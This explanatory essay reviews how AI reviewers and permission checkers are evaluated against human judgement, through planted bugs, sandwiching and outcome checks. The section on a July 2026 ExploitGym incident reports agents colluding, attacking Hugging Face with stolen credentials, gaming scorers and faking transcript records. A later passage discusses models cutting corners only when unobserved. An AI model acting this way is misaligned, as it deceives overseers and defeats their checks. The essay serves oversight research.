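This test also had no human group, but a permission prompt would have shown people the same uninformative command. If people and a model scored the same on these tasks, it would mean only that both were guessing. To improve oversight, a developer could give either of them a report like Caper's, and it would be worth testing which of them uses it better.

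### Results that expire

All of these results apply to particular versions of products that change every few weeks. Auto mode's checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and on Claude Sonnet 5 in the November test. Auto-review first used GPT-5.4, and the version that Yang and colleagues tested used GPT-5.6 Luna. When Anthropic published its comparison in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results.

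Both tools are updated often. The prompt injection comparison in July used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, while the November study used 2.1.311 and 0.164.0. By 18 November, Codex had already reached 0.169.1, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, a log of software changes. Many updates don't affect the permission checker, and 0.169.1 was only a maintenance release, but users can't tell from the version number whether an old miss rate still applies.

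The companies could deal with this by keeping a private set of dangerous and harmless actions, running every new version of the checker on it, and publishing how often that version approves dangerous actions and blocks harmless ones. They should run each case several times, because the checker doesn't always give the same answer, and replace some of the cases for each version. This would cost far less than hiring another thousand testers.

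The human results will also become outdated, but for a different reason. The testers in Anthropic's study saw dozens of prompts, most of them routine. With auto mode as the default, users see a prompt mainly after the checker has blocked several actions in a row. They might read a rare prompt more carefully, or they might have lost the habit of reading prompts at all. They will also be judging harder cases, because the checker will have handled the easy ones. Nobody has yet measured how well people judge these prompts, though both products still rely on them to do so.

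## What counts as evidence when people cannot check the work?

Agreement with people measures quality only when people are usually right. Suppose people judge whether 1,000 difficult pieces of work are correct, and 600 of their verdicts are right. A perfect reviewer would agree with them on only 600. A reviewer that had picked up their habits might agree with them on 900, but at most 700 of its verdicts could be right. An agreement score would rank this reviewer above the perfect one.

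Even on short tasks, the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were wrong about 58.5% of one trained model's answers, so a perfect judge would have agreed with them less than half the time. When people supervise a task poorly, their approval doesn't show that the work is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the same warning about using AI agents for safety research.

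### Too much to read or too hard to judge

Sometimes people can't check the work because there is too much of it. If a company has ten million short transcripts and a person can judge each one in a minute, people can read a random sample of 1,000 and use it to estimate the automated reviewer's error rates. Measuring rare failures takes a larger sample, but each human verdict is still useful evidence.

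Sampling doesn't help when the work is too difficult for people to judge. If nobody can tell whether a security design is sound, reading 1,000 designs will still produce unreliable verdicts.

Very long transcripts fall in between. A person could probably judge a two-million-token transcript, but reading it would take about 100 hours. Reading only a few passages can mislead, because the meaning of a step often depends on what came before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes an apparent lack of research on how people could keep up with so much output, for example when AI agents write code and run experiments.

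### An investigation that relied on AI reviewers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer.

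For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. At two million tokens each, the transcripts alone would take one person about 65 years to read full-time.

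The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits. They read selected excerpts and checked what they could, but the agents' own reports came to more than a thousand pages. The investigators give three reasons for doubting the results:

- **Errors that nobody caught.** One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The investigators missed some of these errors for a while and expect that others remain.
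- **Slanted summaries.** The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.
- **Possible deception.** About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators noticed no lies in its reports but were not confident that they would have.

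The investigators did not claim that the AI review was as good as human review. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports, but they say they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. This is more informative than a claim of parity because it distinguishes the review they would have liked from the one they could get.

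It is still a judgement, not a measurement. A longer investigation could have tested it by having people and the analysis agents each review 100 passages of about 20,000 tokens, which would take a person roughly an hour per passage.

An agent's report that something happened is easier to trust than some other findings, because the agent can point to the passage and a person can read it. For instance, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and had an agent search the transcripts for who wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. With one message left unmatched, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from agents outside the dataset is about 4.7%. If only the 93 exact matches count, the bound is about 13%.

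A report that something did not happen is much harder to check. An early search for deception missed that agents were faking records of their own actions, so that transcripts showed different commands or results from the real ones. After the investigators came across some examples, they searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. Faked records could also mislead a person who read every word. The investigators also report that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but this finding relies on the same kind of search, which they say could have missed stronger examples.

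### Planted errors

Evaluators can avoid relying on human verdicts by planting an error themselves. A subtle bug in a program may be very hard to find, but whoever inserted it knows where it is.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique then judged whether it had caught the bug.

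The people in the comparison were contractors from the pool that reviewed answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. They are a much stronger baseline than people clicking through permission prompts. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs, even though the contractors had chosen bugs that were hard for AI critics. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely do better than the models.

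The models also reported far more trivial or invented problems than people did, so they missed fewer problems but did not necessarily review better overall. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented problems.

The planted bugs also tended to be more serious and harder for people to spot than the mistakes models make naturally. A second test used natural bugs, but a person had already caught every one, so it couldn't show how well the models catch natural bugs that people miss.

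In a further experiment, OpenAI looked for such mistakes by running CriticGPT on training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its comments, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. Without CriticGPT, a second person gave a similarly low rating to 6% of answers rated flawless. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 24% seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, people using it would have lowered the ratings of 6% of the total, the same share as a second person working without it, but they would have reread only a quarter as many answers. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes, since a critique can be persuasive but wrong.

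More recently, researchers have planted errors in the AI reviewer's own verdicts to see whether people notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The researchers excluded cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error required outside knowledge, because it would have been hard to say which score was wrong. But people are also most likely to accept an AI's mistake in those cases.

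### What happens after the review

Another substitute for human agreement is to check later whether the reviewer was right. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that comments on every proposed code change in which it finds a problem. Code authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments.

This figure is a weak measure of review quality. Authors may follow a wrong comment because it is easier than arguing, or ignore a right one because they are in a hurry. They often use Codex to make the change, so a model may be involved in both the comment and the fix. The figure also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

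A reviewer can even raise the share of its comments that authors act on by commenting less. Suppose a set of code changes contains 100 bugs, and authors act on every correct comment and no others. A cautious reviewer makes 20 comments, 16 of them correct, so authors act on 80%. A thorough reviewer makes 150 comments, 75 of them correct, so authors act on 50%. But the cautious reviewer misses 84 bugs, while the thorough one misses 25.

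OpenAI deliberately made its reviewer cautious, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Its aim is to choose comments that maximise

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

This is a sensible product design, but it means a high rate of code changes partly reflects how selective the reviewer is.

The rate was 46% for comments on code written by Codex and 53% for comments on code written by people. The comparison matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex code, so it might overlook its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they don't specify how close the rates must be to count as similar. The lower rate could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people pay less attention to comments on code they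 didn't write.

Another test measured how many known bugs the reviewer could find with less computing time. Its performance fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that people had already identified, so it couldn't measure whether the reviewer could find new ones.

Counting bugs found later would be a better measure. OpenAI reports that fewer accepted changes now need follow-up fixes, but it gives no figures, and better coding models could also explain the improvement. Randomly assigning changes to human or automated review would rule out that explanation, though the count would still miss flaws that caused no visible trouble.

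### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result only at the end. Evaluators could test an automated reviewer in the same way, by letting only non-experts help build it and then scoring it against experts.

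Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams, which were too difficult for most participants. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. The two sets therefore cover both reasons why people can't check work:

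| | Exam questions | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model's help | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model closed about two-fifths of the gap between the model alone and the experts. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did better without help than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which wouldn't be possible in real use. When their combined vote on the exam questions reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

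The improvement may not show any skill at judging the model. On the exam questions, people alone would score 57% if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options. If they answered what they knew and copied the model on everything else, they would score about 80%, assuming the model was equally accurate on the questions they knew and the ones they didn't. The model was probably more accurate on the questions people knew, so their score from copying would be lower, but copying could still explain much of the gain.

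In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this explanation in the original data. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers then ran a new experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly.

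People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always copying its original answer. Showing them arguments for both answers didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, though it helped when the model was wrong.

Results vary by task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt-collection cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant outperformed unaided reviewers by a wider margin than the assistant alone did. This may be because reviewers could check details such as addresses and payment dates against the documents. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. A sandwiching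 test should therefore always include the score people would get by accepting the model's answer.

### From cases with known answers to cases without

Planted errors, later outcomes and sandwiching all test a reviewer on cases where someone eventually knows the right answer. Developers then have to assume that the reviewer will do about as well on the other cases.

Cotra gives a good argument for this assumption. If a method lets non-experts reproduce expert judgements in several fields, and it works for people at several levels of skill, there is no particular reason it should stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better.

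Evaluators can test part of this argument by making the cases harder in steps. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors at each of five levels of difficulty, evaluators can reasonably expect a similar rate one level higher. They can't expect that if the rate falls from 95% to 90%, 80% and then 60% as the cases get harder. Even a steady rate is weak evidence of how the reviewer would do on work far harder than anything in the test.

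The main difficulty is that cases often lack known answers for a reason that may also make the reviewer less accurate. The Hugging Face investigation contains a small example. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the known times were clustered together, so the test mostly covered the parts where estimating was easy. In the worst case, the estimate was about nine hours off.

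Wijk and colleagues recognised this problem and asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of those times had been estimated, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The small effort of getting new answers, instead of relying only on those already available, made the evidence much better.

Models may also behave worse on harder work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games, and most cheated more often as the games got harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often produce extremely misleading output on very hard tasks, and that one AI's output can mislead another. The Redwood report is based mostly on one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but it suggests that AI reviewers may be least reliable on the hard tasks where people most need them.

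An even more serious objection is that the model under review may behave differently when it expects someone to check. Suppose a model does honest work on every task with a known answer but cuts corners on 20% of the others. Evaluators could check 3,000 tasks with known answers, find nothing wrong and put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. Checking more of these tasks would not reveal the 20% failure rate on the others.

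The agents in the Hugging Face incident adapted to the review they expected. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked on faking the recorded actions. They seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which one of them thought might not be recorded. The investigators could read that reasoning and learned from it much of what the agents were trying to do. A model that knew its reasoning would be reviewed might have left less evidence.

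Cotra acknowledges that sandwiching isn't designed to detect a model that behaves well only until it can escape supervision. She expects milder forms of this behaviour to appear first, which would give researchers a chance to study them. The July incident somewhat supports this view, but it can't show how many subtler cases went unnoticed.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making it impossible for the model to tell which cases they will check. They could use problems with unpublished solutions, or choose a few real cases at random after the model has finished and pay experts to examine them thoroughly. If each examination took 200 hours, checking 20 cases would take 4,000 hours. Even if the experts found no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures would be about 14%. This bound is loose, but it applies to the hard cases themselves.

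This works only if experts can settle a case with enough time and effort. When nobody can judge the work directly, developers can ask for evidence that is easier to check, such as an example that proves a claim false. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that a model better at producing such evidence bluffs less. But many important judgements, such as whether a research plan is likely to succeed, don't come with such evidence.
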